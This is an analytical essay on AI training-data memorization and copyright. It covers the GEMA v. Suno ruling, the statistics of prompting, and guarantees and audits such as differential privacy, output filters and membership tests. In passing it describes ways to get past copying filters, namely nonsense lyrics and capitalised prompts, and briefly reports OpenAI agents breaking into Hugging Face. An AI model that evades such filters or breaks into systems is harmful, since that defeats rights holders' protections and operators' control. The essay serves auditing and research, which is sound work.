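| Chorus melody, bar 31 | Falls to A | Stays on C |
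| Beat | Half-time | Twice as fast |
| Trumpet | Solo at the end | No solo at the end, but about 20 seconds of synthetic trumpet after the first chorus |

The judges thought the changes to notes and chords were barely noticeable. Suno objected that the original's distinctive introduction and closing trumpet melody were missing, both of which its own expert had named as original parts of the song. The court replied that the essential elements were still recognisable, and under its test a single recognisable creative element is enough.

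The end of the verse may be the best evidence of memorization. The output drops the A minor chord there, but the melody still stops on A. A generator only following the style would more naturally have ended on a note of the G major chord.

Some of the other similarities are much weaker evidence. The court noted that the output's cool synthesizer sound resembled the original's, but GEMA had asked for "80s, Synth pop". In the chorus of "Rasputin", the melodies match only partly, and the court relied on their identical rhythm to make up for the difference. The syllables and stresses in lyrics help determine the rhythm, so a shared rhythm is weaker evidence of memorization than shared pitches.

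The judges considered older music mainly to decide whether the six songs were original. They accepted that part of the verse of "Rasputin" clearly resembles a Turkish folk song, but held that joining it to a new chorus was creative. They rejected Suno's comparison of "Forever Young" with Pachelbel's Canon and Cat Stevens's "Wild World". These findings justify protecting the songs, but they don't show how often a generator would produce the same notes without having learned them.

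### From a similar output to a memorized song

The court's inference depends on four premises:

1. The song was in the training data.
2. The output contains recognisable parts of the song's music.
3. The prompt did not supply that music.
4. The match was not a coincidence.

If all four are true, the music must have come from the weights. The court counted a song as memorized if the weights contained at least part of its content, as opposed to general patterns. It did not require an exact copy.

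The main dispute was over the prompts. Suno argued that the lyrics' syllable count, stresses and even punctuation determined the rhythm and the outline of the melody. The court accepted that a stressed syllable usually falls on a strong beat, but pointed out that the same text can be set to completely different tunes and that no text determines the key, chord sequence or tempo. The court seems right about pitch, because the metre of a text doesn't determine the notes. For example, the words of "Amazing Grace" can be sung to the tune of "The House of the Rising Sun".

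LG München I also cited an experiment by Roh and colleagues, who replaced songs' lyrics with similar-sounding nonsense. Suno still produced music very close to the originals. This suggests that the sound of the words is enough to make Suno reproduce the tune. But it can't rule out Suno's explanation, because the nonsense kept the original syllables and stresses. A better test would use lyrics from songs that weren't in the model's training data.

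The court ruled out coincidence because the songs were long and complex and the outputs matched them extensively. Suno had not claimed coincidence, but said the training data may contain several variations of one work, from which the model learns a strong link between details such as the title or lyrics and musical features such as key and rhythm. A prompt containing those details then tends to produce similar music. Suno called such results "memorization effects" and denied that they prove memorization. However, if the output is a close copy, a learned link from one song's words to that song's music is very close to what researchers mean by memorization.

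Suno also argued that its model's weights were too small to store even 1% of the training data. The court considered this irrelevant because GEMA had never alleged that the model stored everything. The argument is also weak because six songs are a tiny part of a collection of millions, and a melody with its chords takes up far less space than a recording.

Suno accused GEMA of provoking the outputs with thousands of complex prompts over several months. The court called this "simply false". GEMA had entered 3,779 prompts, but only 338 concerned the six songs. Repeating an identical prompt did not steer the model either, since the input, the weights and the resulting probabilities stayed the same. Suno also argued that its terms of use forbid users to enter whole lyrics, but the court dismissed this as irrelevant to memorization.

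According to McBrearty, Suno's lawyers also accused GEMA of cherry-picking. The court held that it did not matter that GEMA had filed only one output per song, because a model can memorize a song without producing it every time. The court was right about memorization, but GEMA still lost part of its case because of its selection. One of its claims required that users could get the songs at a time of their choosing. The court rejected that claim because a user might need up to 176 prompts and GEMA had not filed the other outputs it said it had. GEMA won instead on a broader right, because the court reasoned that with 2.2 million visitors in a single month, Suno would reach the public even if only every fourth or every 176th prompt produced one of the songs.

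### McBrearty's questions

McBrearty wrote before the court had published its reasons. He studied GEMA's published scores for "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan" and found the outputs "very much the same" as the originals, phrase after phrase. But he had doubts about how GEMA had obtained those outputs.

According to the judgment, GEMA typed short labels such as "Latino Pop" in Suno's style field. This matters because a tester can use that field to describe a melody without naming a note, for instance by telling Suno to stay within an octave and to sing the last word of each couplet slightly early.

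McBrearty also wondered whether GEMA had built each attempt on the one before, since Suno lets users keep the melody of an earlier output while changing other settings. In that case, GEMA would have moved gradually toward a known target over the 176 attempts. The court found that GEMA had entered identical prompts in independent runs, which rules this out.

He also suspected that the judges had relied only on listening, though he acknowledged that there might be written expert opinions, which both sides had in fact submitted.

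McBrearty's concern about selection remains. The court explained why repeating a prompt does not steer the model, but that explanation doesn't address choosing the best result from many attempts. GEMA also published scores for three songs it did not sue over, and McBrearty asked whether they had fallen short in some way. The judgment doesn't explain their absence. GEMA signed special agreements with rights holders for the songs in the case, so a lack of such agreements could also be why the other three were left out.

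McBrearty still objected that common musical vocabulary might explain the resemblance. The songs are fairly simple, and their riffs, like the one in "Johnny B. Goode", are familiar far beyond the original recordings. He also noticed that Suno sometimes used a more expected chord than the original, such as C7 instead of C minor in the chorus of "Daddy Cool".

Common vocabulary could easily explain a single riff or chord change, but it explains whole verses and choruses poorly. McBrearty himself accepts that a long series of ordinary gestures is no longer ordinary when it reappears in the same order. The expected chords suggest that the model combined what it had learned from one song with habits it had learned from many. If it learned "Forever Young" from cover versions, it still memorized the composition, and GEMA sued over the composition, not the recordings.

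### What 176 prompts reveal about the rate

McBrearty ended by asking why a model that had memorized a song would need 176 attempts, or even four, to reproduce it. Random sampling can make even a well-memorized passage appear only once in a couple of hundred attempts, so needing many attempts is not evidence against memorization.

Suppose that the 176th prompt for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" was the first to produce the song, that the prompts were independent, and that each had the same chance p of success. The two ends of the 95% interval for p come from

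1 − (1 − p)¹⁷⁶ = 0.025 and (1 − p)¹⁷⁵ = 0.025.

If p were about 0.014%, the lower end of the range, there would be only a 2.5% chance of a success within 176 prompts. At the upper end, about 2.1%, the chance of 175 failures in a row would also be only 2.5%. The highest plausible rate is therefore nearly 150 times the lowest.

If the true rate was 1 in 176, a tester who stopped after fifty prompts would miss the song about three times in four, since (175/176)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.75. A 95% chance of seeing it would take 526 prompts. Suno could therefore have run fifty of GEMA's prompts, found nothing and reported that truthfully, even if the song was in the weights.

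The next table makes the same calculation for all six songs, again assuming that the last prompt was the first success.

| Song | Prompts | 95% interval for the success rate | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of success, at a rate of 1 in the number entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 0.014% to 2.1% | 526 |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 0.020% to 3.0% | 370 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 0.18% to 25% | 41 |
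| "Forever Young" | 12 | 0.21% to 28% | 35 |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 0.32% to 41% | 23 |
| "Mambo No. 5" | 4 | 0.63% to 71% | 11 |

The assumption may well be wrong, because nothing in the judgment shows that GEMA stopped at its first success, and GEMA said it chose the most striking of several infringing outputs. If many of the 352 recordings for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" contained the song, the true rate was far above 2.1%. If only the filed recording did, the rate was about 1 in 352, with a 95% interval from 0.007% to 1.6%. GEMA could have resolved this uncertainty by filing all 676 recordings for the six songs.

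### Why the best of 176 needs a matching control

A high similarity score is much less surprising when it comes from the best of many outputs. Suppose Suno is given the lyrics of a song it has never learned, and one output in 100 reaches a certain similarity score by chance. The best of 352 outputs will reach that score 97% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁵² ≈ 0.97), compared with 8% for the best of eight.

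A fair control for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" would therefore be a Schlager song released after Suno had collected its training data. The tester would enter the control song's lyrics, title and style 176 times, pick whichever of the 352 outputs is closest to that song, and compare its score with the best score for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Comparing GEMA's chosen output with a single control output, or with the average of all 352, would exaggerate the evidence of memorization.

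With 19 control songs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. "Atemlos durch die Nacht" would get that value if its best output scored higher than the best output for every control. The controls would take 3,344 prompts, fewer than GEMA entered altogether. At the subscription price given in the judgment, $30 a month for 2,000 songs, the 6,688 recordings would cost $120.

Selection matters more when the melody is more predictable. A generator that has never learned a song, and picks each note correctly half the time independently of the others, would match a given eight-note phrase in one output out of 256. There would be about a 75% chance that at least one of 352 outputs contained the phrase. For forty notes in a row, the chance would be about one in three billion. But if the generator picked each note correctly 90% of the time, at least one of the 352 outputs would almost certainly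 match all forty.

Nobody in the case measured how predictable lyrics and a genre label make an unknown melody, though it is hard to believe they could make it 90% predictable. Controls would have measured this and tested both of the court's key premises, that the prompts had not supplied the music and that coincidence had not produced it. Suno's explanation would fail if even the best control outputs shared only scattered phrases with the real songs. But if listeners could recognise the control songs too, the court's inference would fail, however closely GEMA's examples matched.

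The controls would probably have supported GEMA on "Forever Young", where long stretches of melody match and GEMA had only 24 recordings to choose from. The outcome is harder to predict for "Mambo No. 5". GEMA had only eight recordings to choose from, and McBrearty thought that a match within four prompts should worry Suno most. But the court described the chorus as essentially one two-bar motif with two variants, and a generator is more likely to produce a short, repetitive tune by chance.

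### Liability and the non-memorization claim

The judgment is good evidence against any claim that v3.5 and v4 never reproduced songs from their training data, since even one appearance of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" in 352 recordings refutes such a claim. The outputs also contradict Suno's statement to the court that its model did not contain its training data, at least for these compositions. They don't show how many other songs the model had memorized or how often ordinary users received a copy.

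Suno's liability depended partly on questions other than whether the model memorized the songs. The court had to decide whether memorization counts as copying under German law, whether the exception for text and data mining covers it, and whether Suno or the user is responsible for an output. It also applied American law to the copies Suno made for training in the United States and rejected Suno's fair-use defence. It did not decide whether the weights are a copy under American law.

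The standard of proof also differed. The judges had to be convinced by the evidence before them, and one reason they gave for refusing an expert on memorization was that Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation. A court can properly hold that failure against a defendant, but an auditor still has to test the alternatives, because a developer's failure to explain an output does not establish how the model produced it.

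The court's match rule was also broad. One recognisable creative element can establish infringement, even if the output changes much of the song. The judges said five of the outputs took such large parts of the originals that there was no doubt. They discussed "Daddy Cool" separately because its output had different chords, a simpler bass line and different string parts. An auditor who required a nearly identical melody might count fewer than six copies.

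The ruling also does not establish what Suno's current service does. Suno told the court it had introduced a filter to stop users from entering copyrighted lyrics word for word. GEMA replied that the filter did not exist when it sued. The judgment mentions a February 2025 forum post by a user surprised to get an error message after entering original lyrics. Such a filter would block GEMA's prompts but leave the weights unchanged, and the nonsense lyrics Roh and colleagues used might still get past it.

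## What can justify a developer's claim

When the major record labels sued Suno in June 2024, its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said its technology was "designed to generate completely new outputs, not to memorize and regurgitate pre-existing content", according to Insurance Journal (2024). Two years later, the Munich court recognised six well-known songs in Suno's outputs. A model can fail to do what its designers intended, so a developer who says that copies are absent or rare needs a better reason than its intentions.

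### Leaving works out of the training data

A model can't memorize a work that its training data doesn't contain in any form. If a developer has a complete record of the training data, and the data contains no copy, cover or quotation of the work and no other model's output that reproduces it, a close match must come from coincidence, a common source, the prompt or a live search. This would be the strongest justification for the developer's claim because it covers every prompt and any number of attempts, but it applies only to the excluded works.

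Excluding a work's own file from the training data is much easier than excluding everything that reproduces its content. Liu and colleagues found that a model can still learn a deleted passage from near-duplicates. Covers cause the same problem in music. A developer that licenses one label's catalogue may receive a cover of a song whose famous recording belongs to a rival label. The developer could truthfully say that it had never trained on the famous recording, but its model could still have learned the tune and the words from the cover.

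A work can also enter a model's training data through another model's outputs. Universal and Sony accuse Suno of allowing this with v6, the generation of models it launched on 9 September 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* (2026) quotes Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, as saying that v6 was "trained entirely from scratch" on different data from its predecessors, none of it from Universal or Sony. He described the data as a combination of licensed music and "user data". Warner, one of the licensors, chose which of its music to provide.

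Nine days later, Universal and Sony sued Suno over 60,202 recordings. They argue that v6 learned from the outputs of older models that Suno had trained on those recordings, and they call it "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* that the complaint alleges knowledge distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce what an older one has learned. Schwarzkopp also reports that Shulman had said in a podcast that v6 builds on the outputs, experience and user data of earlier versions.

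Suno rejects the accusation, but its descriptions of the user data don't quite match. It told Music Business Worldwide that the data consisted of users' preferences, not audio they had uploaded. Suno makes two versions of each song and records which one the user prefers. But Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) reports a later statement in which Suno listed its community's creations as well as their preferences. Songs that users created on Suno are outputs of its older models. Suno's terms of service let it use outputs to improve its models, but this doesn't show that it used them for v6.

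Even preference data can teach a new model to reproduce a song, depending on how the developer uses the data. One method trains a separate program to predict which songs users will like, then adjusts the new model so that its own songs score well, without training it on the songs users judged. Another method, direct preference optimisation, makes the new model more likely to generate the recordings that users preferred. If someone had entered the lyrics of "Forever Young" and preferred the version with Alphaville's melody, this method could teach the new model that melody.

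Direct training on old outputs would be riskier still. If a developer used ten million of them and one in 100,000 was a recognisable copy, the new training data would contain 100 copies. Most would probably come from a few famous songs, because users enter those lyrics most often, and repetition makes memorization more likely.

Nobody outside Suno and the lawsuit can currently tell which of these happened. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno's formal answer of 20 October admitted training on audio from YouTube, pleaded fair use and denied the remaining allegations. The court has not ruled. Even if the labels are right about how Suno trained v6, they would need evidence from v6's outputs to show that it reproduces any of the 60,202 recordings.

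PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) explains that the labels' first complaint named 560 recordings as examples because Suno would not disclose what it had used. The labels know which recordings Suno used for its older models only because a court gave them access to the training data. Sony identified another 30,442 works in the same way in its case against Udio, a rival generator, according to Music Business Worldwide (2026). Most songwriters have no such access and have to take a developer's word for what it excluded.

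### Certificates and statements that outsiders can't check

Certification is one way to avoid relying entirely on the developer's word. The organisation Fairly Trained certifies companies whose training data is licensed, openly available, in the public domain or their own. It also requires them to keep careful records. Water & Music's *How music AI content and copyright detection actually works*, apparently written in 2024, counted 13 certified music and voice companies.

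Water & Music considered the technical rigour of such certificates unclear. Fairly Trained had removed the image company BRIA AI from its list after questions arose about BRIA's training data, without explaining the removal or why its own review had found no problem. A certificate based on a company's records is unreliable if those records are wrong or incomplete. Scanning the data itself would be a better check. The developers of Stable Audio Open, for example, used audio fingerprints to find and remove copyrighted recordings from their data. However, an ordinary fingerprint identifies a particular recording, so it may miss a cover of the same song.

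Even a perfect certificate of this kind would show only that the developer had permission to use the training data, not whether the model had memorized it. A model trained entirely on licensed songs could qualify even if it reproduced every one of them.

A statement about training data is hard to check when only the company has the records, as a dispute over a biology finding shows. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

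The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) covers a dispute in which Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

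The resemblance does not refute Anthropic's statement, because the DNA databases could be a common source. But outsiders couldn't confirm the statement either, since they had neither the training data nor the access logs. To a reader without those records, "we did not train on your data" is testimony from an interested party. It may well be true, but it is weaker evidence than a list of training files that an independent examiner has searched.

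### Removing repeated copies

Deduplication can greatly lower the risk of memorization. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that when a sequence occurred ten times in the training data, language models generated it about 1,000 times as often, on average, as a sequence that occurred once. Removing nine of the ten copies can therefore reduce the risk far more than tenfold.

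A developer that deduplicates its training data can fairly claim that its model reproduces that data less often than it otherwise would. To say how much less often, it has to compare models trained with and without deduplication, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2. It can't claim that the model never reproduces training data, since a model may memorize a text that appears only once.

Deduplication also depends on what the software treats as a duplicate. In music, a program may recognise two uploads of one recording but keep the live version, the karaoke track and thirty covers of the same song. To deduplicate the composition, the developer would have to group all of these and keep only one. That would remove many recordings the developer might want for their different voices and instruments, so unless the developer explains its method, "we deduplicated our training data" probably doesn't mean that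 it kept only one version of each composition.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Consider two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one example is missing from D′. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

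P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The same limit applies with D and D′ swapped. The result can be anything someone learns by using the model, such as "the model outputs this page of a diary within 1,000 attempts". A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If a model trained without the diary page has a one-in-a-million chance of outputting it, training on the page can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ. This limit applies to every possible prompt, so it supports a stronger claim than any finite number of test prompts could. It holds only if the developer carried out the method correctly.

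Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each example can change the weights in one step of training and then adding random noise to the update. The noise hides the effect of a single example. A pattern that occurs in thousands of examples changes the weights in the same direction each time, so the model can still learn it.

A work that appears many times in the training data can be reproduced for the same reason. With k copies, the factor rises from e^ε to e^(kε). The next table continues the example with ε = 2 and ignores the much smaller effect of δ.

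| Copies of the page in the training data | Factor | Highest chance of output, if it would be one in a million without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 55 | 55 in a million |
| 3 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | No useful limit |

The last row means that the guarantee no longer rules out the model outputting the page, not that the model would output it. For a song whose lyrics appear on thousands of websites, differential privacy for single examples guarantees essentially nothing.

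Google used the method to train an entire language model, VaultGemma, which has a billion weights. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens as the much larger Gemma 2 27B. The guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 800 words. The same document could appear in the training mixture up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Each repeated sequence counts as a separate example under the guarantee, so the table applies directly to repeated text in VaultGemma.

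A novel of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 sequences. If each passage occurs only once, the guarantee still limits word-for-word copying, because the model can't output the whole novel without outputting each protected passage. But the characters and plot recur throughout the book, so the model can learn them from many sequences together, and the guarantee gives no useful limit on copying them.

The researchers also ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages and found no copies, either exact or within an edit distance of 10%. If the passages were a random sample, the zero-count limit is about three exact completions per million. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy had detectable memorization. VaultGemma's small size may explain some of the difference, since larger models generally memorize more.

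The protection comes with a large loss in performance. VaultGemma scored 11.24 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 39.75 for Gemma 3 1B, which is about the same size. Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma as about as useful overall as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), it also averaged lower on factual accuracy for science questions, 39.5% against 50.4%. Gemma 3 had a newer training recipe, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap. A developer selling a leading model would still be reluctant to accept a loss close to this size.

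### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed a guarantee designed for copyright in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). Their idea was to compare the real model with a "safe" model that had no access to the work. The real model is near access-free, with limit k for prompt x, if for every work w and every possible answer y

P(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × P_safe(y | x),

where P_safe is the probability given by the model trained without w. With k = 1, for example, no answer can be more than twice as likely as it would be from the safe model. This is a mathematical counterpart of access in copyright law.

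One way to build such a model is to split the training data into two parts, with each copyrighted work in only one of them, and train a model on each part. For each possible answer, the developer takes the smaller of the two probabilities, then scales the results so that they add up to one. In this invented example, only the first model trained on the song:

| Possible answer | First model | Second model | Smaller value | Combined model |
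|---|---|---|---|---|
| The song's verse | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| New verse A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| New verse B | 0.2 | 0.399999 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The first model would return the song's verse half the time, but the combined model does so only about twice in a million attempts. The smaller values add up to about 0.5, so scaling them to total 1 doubles them, and k is about 1. If the two models agreed less, the total before scaling would be smaller and k would be larger.

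The method fails if the song is in both parts of the data. Both models may then give its verse a high probability, and taking the smaller value no longer removes it. For a popular song, the developer would have to put every cover, quotation and lyric page in the same part.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, raised a deeper objection: a near access-free model can still let a user copy a work word for word. One reason is that the limit applies to each prompt separately. A model that has memorized a 100-word poem might correctly answer questions such as "What is the seventh word?" If the safe model, which has never seen the poem, would guess each word correctly one time in 16, every answer satisfies the limit with k = 4. After 100 questions, the user has the whole poem. The limit for the entire conversation is k = 400, which allows the poem to be 2⁴⁰⁰ times as likely as under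 the safe model.

Cohen proposed a definition based on the user's whole interaction with the model. A user is blameless if their chance of copying a work would be at most β when using a model trained without that work. The training method must keep a blameless user's chance of copying with the real model below another small number, κ. Someone who pastes in half a song and asks for the rest may not be blameless, because even a model that had never seen the song might help them copy it. β can't be extremely small, since anyone might reproduce a short piece of original expression by chance.

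Cohen proved that differential privacy provides this kind of protection if the training data contains at most one item derived from each copyrighted work. That condition is very hard to meet with web data. These guarantees may be useful for a small, well-documented collection, but no developer could honestly apply them to a famous song without first finding all its versions.

### Output filters

A filter compares each answer with a list of protected works and blocks the matches. At best, it supports the claim that customers will not receive copies the filter detects. The model may have memorized the works just as thoroughly as it would have without the filter.

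*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that perfectly blocked word-for-word copies of training text. The filtered models could still leak the text in slightly altered form. For example, if a tester wrote the prompt in capital letters, the model would continue the memorized passage in capitals, which no longer matched the original exactly. A filter that also blocked approximate matches would catch this, but loosening the match further would block more text that was not copied.

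A filter's recall is the share of copies it catches. If the unfiltered model would give users 50 copies per million answers and the filter catches 95% of them, 2.5 per million still get through. A developer who measured that recall on ordinary conversations can't assume it holds when people try to evade the filter. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, got past the safeguards of two commercial models.

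The choice of detector matters even more for music. Suno has committed to using audio fingerprinting, according to Music Business Worldwide. Fingerprinting would be a sensible way to stop the model from returning an existing recording, but it would probably have missed the outputs in the Munich case, which were new performances of existing compositions.

Suno also blocks prompts that request songs in the likeness of a known artist or song, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). This makes copying less likely, but it doesn't check the music, so a copied melody could still appear in response to a prompt that named no song or artist.

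Filters are valuable despite these gaps, since most users never try to get around them. But they work only while they are on, so a developer that releases the weights, or lets business customers use the model without filters, can no longer make the same claim.

### Measured limits

The remaining way to justify the claim is to test the model and report how often it copied its training data. Testing requires no theory of why copying should be rare, but the results support a claim only about the works, prompts, match rule and model version that the developer tested.

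Google has published such measurements for its Gemma models. For the first generation, researchers ran the 50-token test on 10,000 documents from each part of the training data. *Gemma* (2024) reports that allowing small differences increased the amount of text counted as memorized by roughly half. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports much less memorization overall, but approximate copies were about 24 times as common as exact ones, so the exact rate alone would leave out most of the copying.

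Google explains in a footnote to its reports that it does not state or imply that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy. This is sensible because these rates measure only outputs and can't show whether the model holds a copy.

The copyright case Kadrey v. Meta shows how a measured limit can be accurate for some works and misleading for others. Thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. According to the evidence, even prompts designed to make Llama regurgitate its training data drew no more than about 50 words from any of their books. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use, but stressed that the ruling affected only those thirteen authors because the case was not a class action.

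The finding about outputs was just as limited. Cooper and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 70B agree with that finding for *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff Richard Kadrey, but the same model had memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter book. Meta could therefore claim that Llama would not reproduce substantial parts of the plaintiffs' books, but could not extend that claim to books in general. Another writer would learn little from the plaintiffs' results without knowing how their own book compared with the plaintiffs' in fame and in how often its text was repeated in the training data.

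A good result on a simple test is also less reassuring after the later book studies, because repeated continuation requests and looser match rules can reveal copying that such a test misses. A developer who reports a low rate should therefore say which methods it tried, and test again when researchers find better ones.

### The data-protection standard

European data-protection law has a similar but stricter standard. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advised in Opinion 28/2024 on AI models that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant": that of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and that of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone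 else is reasonably likely to use.

The board gave no number for "insignificant". It expects regulators to judge each case from the developer's documentation, including records of how the developer selected and filtered the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks. A developer who can't document effective measures may fail the test even if nobody has extracted any data from the model.

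A low rate on a 50-token copying test is weak evidence for this standard, because personal data can be short. A model can leak someone's private telephone number in a newly written sentence without copying any sentence from its training data. Google found some potentially personal data in the memorized text of the first Gemma models and none in that of Gemma 3. The later result is encouraging, but *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes the rate only as below the detection thresholds. Researchers would need separate tests that ask for names, addresses and other facts in many ways.

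France's regulator, the CNIL, gave developers more detailed guidance in July 2025. The CNIL recommends testing a model with attacks that try to recover personal data. It also accepts that strong safeguards can sometimes take a complete system outside data-protection law, even if the model inside is not anonymous. The same distinction between service and model applies to copyright filters.

### Wordings that the grounds can support

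A developer with the evidence described could make each of the following statements. The figures are invented, except for the privacy settings, which resemble VaultGemma's.

| Ground | Wording it could justify |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | "We did not train this model on any recording of the songs on this list. We searched the training data for covers, lyrics and outputs of our older models, and removed those we found. An outside examiner repeated the search." |
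| Certification | "An independent organisation reviewed our records and found that we had permission to use our training data. It did not test whether the model reproduces that data." |
| Deduplication | "We removed near-identical recordings, but not covers or live versions. In the same test before and after, copies fell from 120 to 10 per million outputs." |
| Differential privacy | "We trained the model with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee is weaker for text that occurs in several sequences." |
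| Near access-freeness | "For any one prompt, no answer is more than twice as likely as it would be from a model trained without the work. This limit does not cover a whole conversation." |
| Output filter | "Our service blocks answers that contain 30 or more consecutive words from the works on our list. The filter does not recognise paraphrases, and the model may still be able to produce the blocked text." |
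| Measured limit | "In March 2026, we tested 10,000 randomly chosen training songs with 100 prompts each and found no copies. Our detector would recognise 80% of copied songs. With 95% confidence, at most about 0.04% of the training songs can be copied in this way." |
| Personal data | "We tested the model with the extraction attacks listed here and recovered no personal data. On this evidence and our training records, we consider the likelihood of recovering it by reasonably likely means to be insignificant." |

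## How outsiders could run the audit

A developer's evidence is more convincing if outsiders can check it. What they can check depends mainly on how much of the system the developer lets them access.

### What each kind of access can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) divides access into four kinds. With black-box access, auditors send prompts and read the answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access includes the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers material around the model, such as training data, documentation and logs.

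| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries | That the service produced a copy, and how often the tested prompts do so | What a filter held back, and whether the company changed the model during the test |
| Output probabilities | How likely the model is to continue a known text word for word | Whether the model would produce the text from prompts nobody tried |
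| Weights | What the model does without filters, on a version that cannot change | Which works the developer trained on |
| Searchable training data | Which training works an output matches, how often each occurs, and which works can serve as controls | How often users receive copies |

Outsiders can refute a claim that a model never reproduces its training data with public queries alone. In the Suno case, GEMA had little more than its own prompts and the company's admission that it had trained on the six songs.

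Auditors can avoid a lot of sampling by using the model's token probabilities. For the 50-token verse with a probability of 0.9 per token, one pass through the model replaces about 580 samples. Probabilities are less useful for music, because a new performance of the same tune has different tokens, and the probability of the original tokens would be little help in detecting it.

An auditor who has the model's weights can switch off every filter and have a computer search for the prompt that best draws out a chosen text. This search can succeed even when the text was not in the training data. Cooper and colleagues used one to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but the same method produced a statement that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. An auditor who uses optimised prompts therefore has to run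 the same search on control texts that the model cannot have seen in training.

An auditor needs more than access to the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the model's internals they could see, how many queries they could make and how large they were. Queries and size mattered more than access for measuring how differently a model treats two groups of people, but access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the answer to one input as the answer to another.

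They did not test for copying, but it seems to follow both patterns. Extra queries can replace access to the probabilities for the verse above, but no realistic number of queries can do so for the least probable memorized passages of *The Da Vinci Code*.

Companies object that deeper access exposes trade secrets and personal data. They have a point, since even ordinary queries can help a rival imitate a model. But companies can also use this objection to limit what an auditor finds out. Goyal and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could investigate only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.

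Auditors can run their tests on the company's own computers, since it has good reason to keep its weights there. The company has much less reason to edit the findings of a copying audit, because competitors could learn almost nothing about building a model from the number of songs it copied.

### Why membership tests cannot prove training use

Songwriters without access to the training data may want to prove that a developer used their work at all. A membership test tries to infer this from the model's behaviour, usually by checking whether the model assigns the work an unusually high probability.

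*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that such tests can't support an accusation that a commercial model was trained on a particular work. A convincing test needs a known false-positive rate, which is the chance of a positive result when the developer had not used the work. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model without the work, which outsiders can rarely do.

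Researchers have tried three substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with each. Two rely on publication dates. One compares the work with others that appeared after training ended, but newer articles mention newer events, so a model may predict the older article better even if it never trained on it. The other uses only works from just before and just after the cut-off date, which removes most of that difference. But it can't test older works, and the developer may have collected the source of those works months before the cut-off.

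The third substitute is to compare a published work with unpublished drafts. To show what can go wrong, Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked the hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never seen the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles use the published name.

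Newer methods use better statistics but still depend on the comparison works. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) split a document into passages and combine the evidence so that a few strongly memorized passages can stand out. They then rank the document against others known to be absent from training and control the false-discovery rate across a collection.

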